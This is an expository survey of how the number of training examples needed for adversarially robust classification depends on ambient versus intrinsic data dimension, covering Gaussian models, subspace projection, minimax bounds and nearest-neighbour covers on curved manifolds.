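# Intrinsic and ambient dimension in the sample cost of adversarially robust learning

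## Robust risk, sample cost and the two dimensions of data

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, such as "cat" to a photograph. In adversarially robust learning, the classifier must give the right label even after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to the input that the rules allow. Image classifiers that do very well on ordinary photographs often mislabel them after changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples.

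In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers on how training data affect robustness. They concluded that a robust model needs more training examples than a merely accurate one, and that the number rises with the number of features in an input, called the ambient dimension, d. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d is 3,072. Almost every choice of those 3,072 values looks like static, and there are comparatively few ways to change a photograph gradually into similar photographs. The number of independent directions in which the data vary around a typical point is the intrinsic dimension, k. It is not obvious whether d or k determines the number n of training examples that a robust classifier needs.

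### Perturbations and robust risk

Let an input x be a vector of d numbers with a true label y, either +1 or −1, and let f be a classifier. The ordinary error of f is the probability that f(x) differs from y on a random example. An adversary may add to x any vector v from a perturbation set, usually all vectors of size at most some radius ε. The two most important measures of size here are the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary length (the square root of the sum of squared coordinates), and the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest absolute value of any coordinate. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the adversary can move every coordinate by up to ε at once.

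The robust risk of f is the probability that some allowed perturbation of a random input makes f wrong:

R_ε(f) = P[ there is an allowed v with f(x + v) ≠ y ].

The adversary can leave x unchanged (v = 0), so robust risk is never below ordinary error. The difference, called the boundary risk, is the probability that f labels x correctly but mislabels some point within the adversary's range.

Suppose that inputs have four coordinates and that f outputs the sign of their sum. The score of an input is this sum times the true label, so a positive score means a correct answer. Of ten equally likely inputs, one has score −0.2, two have score 0.3 and seven have score 2. With ε = 0.1, an ℓ∞ adversary can move all four coordinates by 0.1 and lower any score by 0.4, which flips the predictions for the two inputs with score 0.3. Ordinary error is then 10%, robust risk 30% and boundary risk 20%. An ℓ2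 adversary with the same ε does best by moving each coordinate by 0.05, which lowers the score by only 0.2. Robust risk then equals the ordinary error of 10%, and boundary risk is zero.

The ℓ∞ adversary did more harm because its perturbation was longer. Four coordinates of 0.1 make a vector of ℓ2 length 0.2. The ℓp norm is the p-th root of the sum of the coordinates' absolute values raised to the power p. For p at least 2, a perturbation of ℓp size ε has ℓ2 size at most ε·d^(1/2−1/p). The factor d^(1/2−1/p) is 1 for ℓ2, d^(1/4) for ℓ4 and √d for ℓ∞. A vector whose coordinates all have the same absolute value reaches this bound. On a CIFAR-10 image with colour values between 0 and 1, a perturbation of ℓ∞ size 8/255 (about 0.03) can have an ℓ2 size of up to about 1.7. The ∞→2 norm measures how much of that length remains after projection onto a subspace.

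Gourdeau (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, distinguishes two notions of robust risk. Under the "constant-in-the-ball" notion, used above, f must give the label of the original x at every point the adversary can reach. Under the "exact-in-the-ball" notion, f must give each perturbed point its own true label. The two notions coincide if no allowed perturbation changes the true label. If ε is large enough for the adversary to reach the whole space, the best classifier under the constant-in-the-ball notion gives every input the same label, while the exact-in-the-ball notion still requires f to match the true labelling everywhere.

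Robust sample complexity is the number of training examples a learner needs to bring robust risk below a target, such as 1%, with high probability over the draw of the examples.

### The Gaussian model

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, compared ordinary and robust sample complexity in a model simple enough to solve. The model has a fixed mean vector θ of length √d in d dimensions, so a typical coordinate has size about 1. The learner does not know θ. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a point x drawn from a Gaussian centred at yθ, with independent noise of standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The two classes therefore form round clouds centred on opposite sides of the origin. σ may grow with d but must stay below a small constant times d^(1/4).

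One example can be enough for ordinary accuracy. Multiplying the single training input by its label gives a weight vector w for a linear classifier, which outputs the sign of the inner product of w and x. When d is large, w is a poor estimate of θ, because it equals θ plus noise of length about σ√d, many times the length of θ. The classifier still works because the errors in the separate coordinates mostly cancel in the inner product. If w is scaled to length 1, the score of a fresh example averages about √d/√(1+σ²), roughly √d/σ, with standard deviation σ. The ratio of mean to standard deviation is then about √d/σ², which stays constant if σ grows like d^(1/4). A small enough constant in front of d^(1/4) makes the ratio large enough for 1% error. Schmidt and colleagues prove this for σ up to about d^(1/4)/10.7.

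An ℓ∞ adversary shifts each coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight, so the shifts add up instead of cancelling, and the score falls by ε times the sum of the absolute weights (the ℓ1 norm, which is dual to ℓ∞). For a unit vector with its weight spread over all the coordinates, that sum is of order √d. The adversary therefore removes about ε√d from a score of about √d/σ, and the one-example classifier fails once ε passes roughly 1/σ, a threshold that shrinks towards zero as d grows. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in w and raises the typical score to √d/√(1+σ²/n). For small ε, this exceeds ε√d only if n is larger than about ε²σ², which is of order ε²√d when σ is of order d^(1/4).

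The formal upper bound in Schmidt and colleagues assumes σ ≤ d^(1/4)/32. With high probability, the averaged classifier then has robust risk of at most 1% after training on one example if ε ≤ d^(−1/4)/4, or on 64ε²√d examples if ε is between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. The lower bound covers every learning algorithm, including nonlinear ones and those with unlimited computing power. It assumes that θ itself has a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions. If n is at most ε²σ²/(8 log d), the expected robust risk is at least (1 − 1/d)/2, which is close to random guessing. With σ proportional to d^(1/4), the two bounds match up to constants and a factor of log d.

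The proof of the lower bound is short. After n examples, the learner's posterior over θ is a Gaussian centered at a shrunken average of the data. If every coordinate of that average is at most ε in size, the adversary can subtract the average from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Given the training data, both classes then have the same distribution, centered at the origin, so no rule can separate them.

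These bounds show how the number of examples needed grows with d, but their constants do not indicate real sample sizes. At d = 3,072 and ε = 1/4, the upper bound is 222 examples. The lower bound, even at the largest σ for which the one-example theorem holds, stays below one example until d exceeds 10^11. By direct calculation, with d = 3,072, σ = 4.8 and each coordinate of θ equal to +1 or −1, one example gives an ordinary error of about 1% but a robust risk of nearly one half at ε = 1/4. Five examples bring the robust risk below 1%. The gap between ordinary and robust learning is therefore small but real at the dimension of an image, and it grows in proportion to √d if σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4).

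The √d comes from both the adversary's norm and the data's spread across all d dimensions. An ℓ2 adversary with a fixed radius ε lowers the score of a unit-length w by only ε, which is negligible beside a typical score of order d^(1/4), so robustness to it requires almost no extra samples here. The data fill all d dimensions because the noise is equally strong in every direction, and θ may point anywhere. Schmidt and colleagues point out that a learner with prior information about θ could escape the lower bound. Knowing that the data occupy only a few directions would be such information, so the Gaussian model is only a starting point for the question of dimension.

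Robust learning in a large ambient dimension does not always need these extra examples. In a second model from the same paper, every coordinate is +1 or −1, and each agrees with its class's pattern slightly more often than not. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer of the two values undoes any ℓ∞ change smaller than 1, so a single example is enough for both accuracy and robustness. Linear classifiers cannot round, and they still need on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, at the perturbation sizes they can withstand. A rounding layer greatly reduced the number of examples that networks needed on MNIST, whose nearly black-and-white images of handwritten digits resemble the model, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose images do not.

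### Intrinsic dimension and codimension

The simplest data of low intrinsic dimension lie on a linear subspace. Every input is then a linear combination of k fixed, independent vectors, and k is the intrinsic dimension. The codimension, d − k, is the number of independent directions orthogonal to the subspace. The orthogonal projection Π maps an input to its component in the subspace. Any perturbation v is the sum of an on-manifold perturbation, Πv, which keeps the input on the subspace, and an off-manifold perturbation, v − Πv, which is orthogonal to it.

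A manifold is the curved counterpart of a linear subspace. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) describes it as a smooth object on which k coordinates suffice to describe the neighbourhood of any point. The surface of a ball in three-dimensional space has intrinsic dimension 2, and a helix has intrinsic dimension 1. At each point, a flat k-dimensional space called the tangent space touches the manifold and approximates it, but only nearby. The whole manifold may need more than k linear dimensions. No plane contains a helix, and Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux construct k-dimensional manifolds that do not fit in any linear subspace of fewer than 2k dimensions. This matters for robustness because a small k does not mean that one linear projection can remove the unused directions.

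Estimates of k for real images are low, but they vary with the method and its settings. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, report 13.4 and 14.9 for MNIST, whose images have 784 coordinates, and 27.7 and 31.7 for CIFAR-10. The lower figure in each pair comes from a maximum-likelihood method, which infers k from how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance, and the higher from a method that uses only each point's two nearest neighbours. Local principal component analysis, which counts the directions of large variance in small patches of data, instead gives MNIST the higher dimension, with 38 against 9 for CIFAR-10. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, used a maximum-likelihood estimator and obtained between 7 and 13 for MNIST and between 13 and 26 for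 CIFAR-10 as they raised the number of neighbours from 3 to 20. In a study of CIFAR-10 classifiers, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) estimates the dimension of natural images at about 24 by the two-neighbour method and about 10 by a variance-based measure. Some of the spread is unavoidable because the dimension depends on the scale at which it is measured. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018) illustrates this with a flat sheet that has a little noise in many directions, which has dimension 2 only at distances well above the noise. None of these estimates is reliable to within a factor of two, but all are below 40, and any of them puts the codimension of CIFAR-10 above 3,000.

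There is good experimental evidence that the number of examples needed for ordinary accuracy depends mainly on the intrinsic dimension k. Pope and colleagues trained networks to tell two breeds of dog apart in pictures from an image generator whose number of free inputs they could set. With the image size fixed, raising the number of free inputs from 16 to 128 increased the number of examples the networks needed to reach a given test error. With the free inputs fixed at 128, enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side had little or no effect. These experiments did not test adversarial robustness. Ordinary accuracy only requires a network to classify points from the data distribution correctly, whereas a robust classifier must also be right at nearby points that no natural image occupies.

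### Existence, sample size and training

The claim that high dimension makes classifiers fragile can mean that no robust classifier exists, that finding one takes too many examples, or that the usual training methods fail to find one. The literature often conflates these claims, though evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

Whether a robust classifier exists depends only on the distribution of the data and on the perturbation set. If inputs of different classes always lie more than 2ε apart, giving each point the label of the nearest class achieves zero robust risk. Robustness is hard to achieve for data spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, because even a small region of errors can lie close to a large share of all points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, asks whether real data have enough low-dimensional structure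 to avoid this problem. In the Gaussian model, a robust classifier exists, but it is hard to find because the learner does not know θ. When the coordinates of θ are +1 or −1, the linear classifier with weights θ withstands any fixed ε below 1 once d is large.

Robust sample complexity is the number of examples that suffice for robust learning, and it depends heavily on the assumptions made about the distribution. In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) proved that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to constant factors, when the guarantee must hold for every distribution. Their bound is proportional to the VC dimension of the class of candidate classifiers, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026)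 reaches a bound of the same kind and removes an explicit dependence on ambient dimension from earlier results on a relaxed form of the problem.

This is consistent with the Gaussian lower bound. Linear classifiers through the origin in d dimensions have VC dimension d, so ordinary learning needs on the order of d examples on the worst distribution. On the easier Gaussian model, ordinary learning needs one example and robust learning needs about √d, both fewer than in the worst case. The distribution-free theorems therefore leave open how many examples learning needs on data with special structure, such as low intrinsic dimension. They also rely on the constant-in-the-ball definition. Under the exact-in-the-ball definition, by contrast, Gourdeau proved that no non-trivial class is robustly learnable for every distribution, even if the adversary can flip only one bit of the input.

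A learning method can fail to find a robust classifier even when it has enough examples. Adversarial training, the standard approach, looks for the candidate with the fewest robust errors on the training set. Hanneke and Shaeiri recall an earlier result that this can fail even for a class of VC dimension one in which some candidate has zero robust risk. Their own learner runs the same procedure on many random subsets of the data, including each example with probability one half, and takes a majority vote. The resulting classifier need not belong to the original class. This freedom is essential because, for some classes and perturbation sets, every learner that must output a member of the class fails. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes problems in which the examples contain enough information to determine a robust classifier, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm, which uses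 the data only through estimated averages, can find it. Ordinary training, which does not use adversarial perturbations, can also produce classifiers that are accurate but not robust. Haldar and colleagues analyse two-layer networks that label fresh data correctly with high probability but change their answer under small off-manifold perturbations.

Experiments on images seldom show whether poor robustness comes from too little data or from a weak training method. When Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, it correctly classified the whole training set even under attack, but only 47% of attacked test images. The experiment could not show whether 50,000 training images were too few for any learner or only for that one.

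## Data on a linear subspace: how projection removes the ambient dimension

Robust learning does not depend on the ambient dimension d when the data lie on a known k-dimensional linear subspace, the adversary's changes have ℓ2 length at most ε, and the learner uses only each input's component in that subspace. The problem is then equivalent to robust learning in k dimensions with the same ε. Real data may not meet these conditions.

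### The projection argument

Let V be the subspace and Π the orthogonal projection onto it. We assume that every input x lies in V, so Πx = x. We also assume that the classifier has the form f(x) = g(Πx), where g is a classifier on V, and that the perturbation set is the ℓ2 ball of radius ε.

An adversary who adds v to x changes the input of g from x to x + Πv. By Pythagoras' theorem, ‖v‖² = ‖Πv‖² + ‖v − Πv‖², so Πv is never longer than v. Every vector in V of length at most ε is also an allowed perturbation, and Π leaves it unchanged. The projected perturbations therefore fill exactly the ball of radius ε in V, and

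R_ε(f) = P[ there is a u in V with ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε and g(x + u) ≠ y ].

The right-hand side is the robust risk of g in k dimensions. A learning method needs the same number of examples here as it does in k dimensions, however large d is.

The learner also loses nothing by ignoring the other directions. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) prove that replacing any classifier f(x) by f(Πx) never raises its robust risk, because any attack on f(Πx) has the same effect as an on-manifold attack on f. The lemma assumes that the last d − k coordinates of the data are all zero, and in that case it holds for every norm. For ℓ2 it extends to any subspace, because rotation preserves ℓ2 length, but the proof does not carry over to tilted subspaces for norms such as ℓ∞. No classifier on all d coordinates can therefore beat the best one on V, so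 lower bounds carry over too.

### A Gaussian example

Some invented numbers illustrate the size of the effect. Let the class means be θ and −θ, with θ in V, and let the noise have standard deviation σ in each of the k directions of V and zero elsewhere. The learner uses the averaging classifier of Schmidt and colleagues, with weight vector w. The worst ℓ2 perturbation points against w and lowers the score by ε‖w‖. The score itself is Gaussian with mean w·θ and standard deviation σ‖w‖, so

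R_ε = Φ̄( (w·θ/‖w‖ − ε)/σ ),

where Φ̄(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, use a version of this formula for any norm and any noise covariance.

A robust risk of at most Φ̄(t) requires w·θ/‖w‖ to be at least m = ε + tσ. After n examples, w equals θ plus noise of standard deviation σ/√n in each of k directions. Two approximations make the condition easy to solve: w·θ is close to ‖θ‖², and ‖w‖² is close to ‖θ‖² + σ²k/n. The condition is then ‖θ‖²/√(‖θ‖² + σ²k/n) ≥ m. Squaring and rearranging gives, for m < ‖θ‖,

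n ≥ σ²k / ( ‖θ‖² (‖θ‖²/m² − 1) ).

Suppose ‖θ‖ = 4, σ = 1, k = 100 and ε = 1, with t = 2 for a target risk of 2.3%. Then m = 3 and n is about 8. Without an adversary, m = 2 and n is about 2. If the noise instead fills all d = 10,000 directions and the learner does not project, d replaces k in the formula.

| Noise | Learner | Examples, no adversary | Examples, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the 100 directions of V | averages | 2 | 8 |
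| In all 10,000 directions | averages | 210 | 800 |
| In all 10,000 directions | projects onto V, then averages | 2 | 8 |

The approximations are good with 8 examples, where chance variation in w typically puts the robust risk between 1.6% and 3.2%. They are rougher with 2 examples, where the ordinary error typically falls between about 1% and 4.5%.

In this example, raising the dimension multiplies the ordinary and robust sample sizes by the same factor. Robust learning needs about 3.9 times as many examples as ordinary learning, whether the noise has 100 directions or 10,000. That ratio depends on how close m is to ‖θ‖. At ε = 1.9 the learner needs about 120 examples in 100 dimensions, and at ε = 2 no finite number is enough, because even a learner who knows θ has a robust risk of 2.3%.

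The learner in the second row needs 800 examples because of the noise outside V. Extra coordinates without noise don't increase the number of examples needed. If the inputs are always zero in the other 9,900 directions, the average of the training inputs lies in V, so w·x equals w·Πx and the learner projects onto V without knowing V. It succeeds with 8 examples, far fewer than it would need to identify the 100-dimensional subspace.

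A linear classifier whose weight vector w lies outside V can be accurate on clean data and still fail badly under attack. Suppose w is θ plus a vector of length 16 orthogonal to V. The extra part has no effect on clean data, and the ordinary error is 0.003%. But an adversary with ε = 1 can exploit the full length of w, about 16.5, and the robust risk is 55%. Robust learning from data on a subspace therefore needs few samples only if the method keeps directions orthogonal to V out of the classifier.

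The example also keeps ‖θ‖ fixed as the dimension grows, whereas in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues θ has length √d. Which assumption is more realistic depends on what the extra coordinates record. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, study inputs that a d-by-k matrix W produces from k hidden variables, with an optional nonlinear function applied to each coordinate. In the linear case, a perturbation of length ε shifts the hidden variables by at most ε divided by the smallest nonzero singular value of W, the smallest factor by which W stretches any vector. If the columns of W are orthogonal and have length 1, this value is 1 and the radius stays at ε, as in the projection argument. If each new coordinate is another random mixture of the same hidden variables, this value typically grows like √d, so a fixed ε matters less as d grows. Javanmard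 and Mehrabi prove that when it grows fast enough, the classifier with the lowest ordinary error also attains the lowest robust risk in the limit. In digit images generated by a model fitted to MNIST, they also found that the gap between ordinary and robust risk closed as the ratio of ambient dimension to the model's rank rose. Their theorem concerns risk when the distribution is known, so it does not give a sample size, but it shows that a large d can even help if the extra coordinates are redundant.

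### Minimax bounds

One example with one learner cannot show that k is the right measure of sample complexity. Minimax bounds are stronger evidence because they bound the risk of the best possible learner on the worst distribution in a family.

For Gaussian classes, Dan and colleagues found the rate for any unknown mean and invertible covariance. To define an adversarial signal-to-noise ratio, S, they let the adversary shift the class mean towards the origin as far as ε allows. S is twice the remaining distance, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The lowest possible robust risk is Φ̄(S/2). In the example above, S is 6, so the best risk is 0.13%. Their learner estimates the mean and covariance, then solves for the most robust linear weights. Its risk exceeds the best possible by an amount of order S·e^(−S²/8)·d/n, and they prove that no learner can improve on this except in lower-order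 factors of S.

The d in this bound is the ambient dimension, because an invertible covariance means there is noise in every direction. On a known subspace, the same theorem applies to the projected inputs, and the rate becomes k/n. Ordinary Gaussian classification has the same dependence on dimension and sample size. The adversary changes only the factor that depends on S. In the example, S falls from 8 to 6, which makes e^(−S²/8) about 33 times larger. This factor of 33 is larger than the 3.9 above because it compares the excess over the best possible risk at equal n, while 3.9 compares the number of examples needed to reach a fixed target of 2.3%.

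Gaussian classes always overlap a little. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, instead assume that some linear classifier has zero robust risk at radius ε. They consider distributions whose ℓ2 diameter is at most a constant multiple of the ℓ2 margin, the distance from the data to the best separating hyperplane. On these distributions, the maximum-margin classifier has expected ordinary error of order 1/n, with no dimension in the bound. But they prove that, for every ℓp norm with p > 1, every learner has robust risk of at least order d/n on some distribution in the family.

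The hard distributions are separable at radius ε but at no larger radius. Many linear classifiers separate the two classes, but only one keeps a distance of ε from both, and the learner can identify it only by seeing examples near the edge of the data in about d different directions. Dimension raises the number of examples needed for robust learning but not for ordinary learning, even though the adversary uses the ℓ2 norm, whereas in the Gaussian example it raised both equally.

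Projection still replaces d by k. The lower bound of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, applied inside V, gives a robust risk of at least order k/n. A matching upper bound follows from the distribution-free theorem of Hanneke and Shaeiri. Half-spaces in k dimensions have VC dimension k + 1, so their learner reaches a robust risk of order k/n whenever some half-space has zero robust risk. Without projection, the theorem gives only order d/n, even if every training input lies on V. This is because the proof counts the ways candidate classifiers can label perturbed points, and perturbations move points off V. Projection also reduces computation. The learner in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* repeats robust training on many resampled data sets. For half-spaces, the number of repetitions is proportional to the dimension, so projection reduces it from order d to order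 k.

The lower bound of order d/n relies on classes that are only just separable after perturbation. If the classes remain separable with an extra ℓ2 margin γ after the adversary has moved every point, Bhattacharjee and colleagues reach an expected robust risk of order Δ²/(γ²n), where Δ is the ℓ2 diameter of the perturbed data. Their algorithm is a perceptron that goes through the examples one at a time, replaces each input with the worst perturbed version of it, and adds that version, times its label, to the weights if it is misclassified. An ℓ2 adversary moves the input parallel to the current weights, so a perceptron that starts from an unperturbed input keeps its weights in V, as averaging does.

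The bound Δ²/(γ²n) does not explicitly include the dimension, but the diameter Δ can depend on it. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each of k directions, typical inputs have squared length about ‖θ‖² + σ²k, so Δ² grows linearly with k. If the noise fills all d directions, Δ² grows with d. The bound is independent of dimension only when the total spread of the data stays fixed as coordinates are added.

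These results all concern linear classifiers or classes of limited VC dimension. Dimension matters much more when the boundary between the classes can have almost any shape. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, assume only that the probability of the label varies smoothly with the input and that few inputs have a nearly even chance of either label. The excess risk, measured against the best ordinary error, has a statistical part that shrinks as n grows and an adversarial part that does not. In a simple case, where the label probability changes at a bounded rate and the share of inputs whose label probability is within t of 1/2 is at most proportional to t, the statistical part is of order n^(−2/(2+d)) and the adversarial part is of order ε.

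The ambient dimension is in the exponent because Zhang and colleagues assume that the data fill a d-dimensional cube. Halving the statistical part takes 2^((2+d)/2) times as many examples, which is 64 times as many in 10 dimensions and about 2 × 10^15 times as many in 100. Projecting onto a known k-dimensional subspace replaces d with k in the exponent, which can make an infeasible problem feasible for this kind of learner. The saving again applies to both ordinary and robust learning, since the statistical part is the same as the known rate for ordinary classification. In the worst case, neither more data nor projection removes the adversarial part, which remains even when the learner knows the distribution.

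### The cost of finding the subspace

The bounds of order k/n assume that the learner knows V. If the inputs lie exactly on V, the learner can recover it from any k linearly independent inputs, without labels. When the inputs have a probability density on V, the first k are linearly independent with probability one. For other distributions, some directions may appear only rarely in the data, but the learner can still project onto the span of the inputs it has seen. Among any n + 1 inputs from V, at most k lie outside the span of the others, so a fresh input falls outside the span of n training inputs with probability at most k/(n + 1). Not knowing V therefore adds at most order k/n to the robust risk, which is the same order as the bounds for a known subspace.

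Noise outside V brings the ambient dimension back. The usual way to estimate V is principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the training inputs vary most. Suppose the variance is s² along some direction of V and τ² along each of the d − k directions outside it. In a sample of n inputs, chance correlations of size about sτ/√n appear between that direction and each noise direction. Each one tilts the estimate by roughly its own size divided by the gap s² − τ². Adding up the squares gives, for small tilts,

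sin²(tilt) ≈ ((d − k)/n) · s²τ²/(s² − τ²)².

The tilt is zero when there is no noise, and the method cannot find the direction when τ = s. For d = 10,000, k = 100 and s = 1, keeping the tilt below 20 degrees requires roughly 900 inputs if τ = 0.1, but about 170,000 if τ² = 0.5. The dependence on d/n agrees with the general result, which Dan and colleagues use, that estimates of a mean and a covariance in d dimensions have errors of order √(d/n) relative to the noise.

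A tilted estimate of V does limited harm. Orthogonal projection onto the wrong subspace still never lengthens a perturbation, so the error doesn't help the adversary. The learner loses only the part of θ that the projection removes. In the example, a tilt of 20 degrees reduces the length of θ from 4 to about 3.76 and raises the number of labelled examples needed from 8 to about 12.

The inputs used to find V also need no labels, which are usually the expensive part of the data. When the noise is equally strong in all 10,000 directions, principal component analysis cannot find V because only the direction of θ stands out, but a linear classifier needs only that direction. By the standard large-sample formula for principal components, about 890 unlabelled inputs locate it well enough for a robust risk of 2.3%, and a single labelled example then almost always shows which side belongs to which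 class. The averaging classifier needed about 800 labelled examples to reach the same risk. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) proves that, in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, one labelled example and enough unlabelled ones give a robust classifier. The unlabelled data should come from a source similar to that of the labelled data. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020), inputs from another domain improved robustness when that domain resembled the labelled data and reduced it when the two were too different.

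### Data near a subspace, and labels outside it

Real data at best lie close to a subspace, but most of the projection argument still holds. Even if x is off V, the classifier g(Πx) depends only on Πx, and the adversary can still move that point by at most ε. The classifier's robust risk is therefore exactly the k-dimensional robust risk on the projected data, wherever the original data lie. However, the guarantee of Dobriban and colleagues that projection loses nothing can fail.

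If the directions outside V contain only noise, projection helps and discards no signal, though it helps only a little when the noise is weak. If each of the 9,900 outside directions in the example has a noise level of 0.1, a learner who averages without projecting needs about 11 examples instead of 8. At a noise level of 0.3 the learner needs about 34, and at 1 it needs 800. The increase depends on the total noise variance outside V, so even very weak noise can require many more examples if it is spread over enough directions.

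Projection can make the target risk unreachable if the directions outside V carry information about the label. For example, if half of ‖θ‖² lies outside V and the noise is equal in every direction, the projected mean has length 2.83, which is below the required m = 3. The lowest possible robust risk then rises from 0.13% to 3.4%, and more examples cannot bring it down to the 2.3% target.

Other information that projection discards helps little against an adversary. Suppose a direction outside V has class means of ±0.5 and noise of 0.05, while θ still has length 4 inside V. Using this direction makes the ordinary error negligible, and dropping it raises the error to 0.003%. But an adversary with ε = 1 can cancel the signal outside V and still move the input by 0.87 inside V. By the formula of Dan and colleagues for the best robust classifier, keeping the extra direction lowers the robust risk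 only from 0.13% to 0.09%. A direction whose class means lie closer to the midpoint than ε is of limited use for robustness, however accurately it predicts the label on clean data.

Principal component analysis cannot distinguish these cases because it ranks directions by variance without using labels. Dobriban and colleagues derive the best ℓ2-robust classifier for Gaussian classes whose means differ only along the directions of least noise. On such data, principal component analysis would keep the noisiest directions, which are useless for classification, and discard the useful ones, unless the distance between the classes added enough variance. Low intrinsic dimension therefore does not make a projection safe without some evidence, from labels or from knowledge of the data, that the discarded directions do not matter.

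Data may also lie near several subspaces, such as one for each class. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) constructs a provably robust classifier for this case, assuming the training inputs are clean and lie exactly on the subspaces. A single linear projection is less effective for such data because ten subspaces of dimension 10 can together span 100 dimensions, and a projection that preserves every input must keep all 100. The same problem arises when data lie on a curved manifold.

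## Curved manifolds: sample and network sizes set by the intrinsic dimension

No single linear projection fits a curved manifold, but the sample size can still be independent of the ambient dimension d. If the classes lie on k-dimensional manifolds with a gap between them, a nearest-neighbour classifier becomes robust after a number of examples that depends on k, the size of the manifolds and the gap. This number can grow exponentially with k, whereas linear classifiers on a subspace need a number of examples proportional to k.

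### Reach, tube and cover

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, model each class as a k-dimensional manifold in d-dimensional space and assume that the classes do not touch. They define the decision axis as the set of points that are equally close to two or more classes and no closer to any other. When a hyperplane can separate the classes, as with two discs of equal size, the decision axis can coincide with the maximum-margin hyperplane, but in general it is a curved surface whose shape depends on the data.

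The reach, r, is the shortest distance from the class manifolds to the decision axis. It equals half the smallest distance between two classes. For two concentric circles of radii 1 and 3 in the plane, the decision axis is the circle of radius 2, so r = 1.

The tube is the set of all points within ε of the manifolds. It has dimension d even when the manifolds are curves, because a perturbation can leave a manifold in any of d − k directions. A classifier that is correct on the whole tube has zero robust risk for every distribution of data on the manifolds. Such a classifier exists whenever ε < r, because the classes are then more than 2ε apart. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use δ-covers to count the examples a learner needs to find such a classifier. A training set is a δ-cover if every point of the manifolds lies within δ of some training example.

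### How dense the training set must be

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. Suppose an adversary moves an input x on one of the manifolds to q = x + v, where v has length at most ε.

1. Every training example from another class is at least 2r from x, so by the triangle inequality it is at least 2r − ε from q.
2. The δ-cover contains a training example within δ of x, which is therefore within ε + δ of q. If δ < 2r, this example has the same class as x.
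3. The closest example to q has the right label if ε + δ ≤ 2r − ε, apart from ties. This is the condition δ ≤ 2(r − ε).

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare this with an idealised form of adversarial training. Their second learner is guaranteed only to label every point within r of a training example correctly. Since q is within ε + δ of an example, the guarantee covers q if ε + δ ≤ r, that is, if δ ≤ r − ε. This learner therefore needs a cover twice as fine as the first learner's. Their Theorem 3 states both conditions and holds for any ℓp norm with p ≥ 1, provided r, ε and δ are all measured in that norm. The idealisation favours adversarial training in one respect, because adversarial training normally uses balls of radius ε rather than r.

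For the two circles with ε = 0.5, nearest neighbour needs δ = 1, which takes 3 well-placed examples on the inner circle and 10 on the outer one. The ball learner needs δ = 0.5, which takes 7 and 19. The totals, 13 and 26, stay the same if the circles' plane lies in a 3,072-dimensional space.

The argument also gives a sample size for random examples, which are less well placed. We can divide the manifolds into N cells, each of diameter less than 2(r − ε). If a new input falls in a cell that contains a training example, nearest neighbour correctly classifies every point within ε of that input. For a cell of probability p, the chance that the new input falls in it and none of the n training examples do is p(1 − p)^n, which is at most 1/(en), where e is about 2.72. Summing over the cells bounds the expected robust risk by N/(en). The circles divide into 25 suitable cells, so about 920 random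 examples guarantee an expected robust risk below 1%, however the data are distributed along the circles.

### The size of a cover

The number of points in a cover depends on k and not on d. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show this for a k-dimensional cube with sides of length s. They place examples on a regular grid with spacing Δ. The points farthest from any example are the centres of the grid cells, at distance Δ√k/2. Setting this distance equal to δ gives Δ = 2δ/√k, and the grid has about

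(s√k / 2δ)^k

points. On a curved manifold, the smallest cover has on the order of (volume)/δ^k points once δ is small compared with the scale on which the manifold bends. Halving δ multiplies the number of examples by about 2^k.

This calculation holds the volume and the reach fixed as d grows, which is not always realistic. Replacing each pixel of an image with a 16-by-16 block of copies multiplies all ℓ2 distances by 16. This multiplies the reach by 16 and the volume by 16^k, and the two changes cancel. As with redundant coordinates on a subspace, a fixed ε matters less after the enlargement. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a fixed ε can matter more as d grows.

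Robustness itself requires a larger sample, by a factor exponential in k. Without an adversary, nearest neighbour is right everywhere on the manifolds if δ is below 2r, but with an adversary δ must be at most 2(r − ε), which multiplies the size of the cover by about (r/(r − ε))^k. At ε = r/2 this factor is 2 for curves and about 17 million for k = 24, one of the estimates for CIFAR-10. In the Gaussian example on a subspace, robustness multiplied the sample size by only 3.9.

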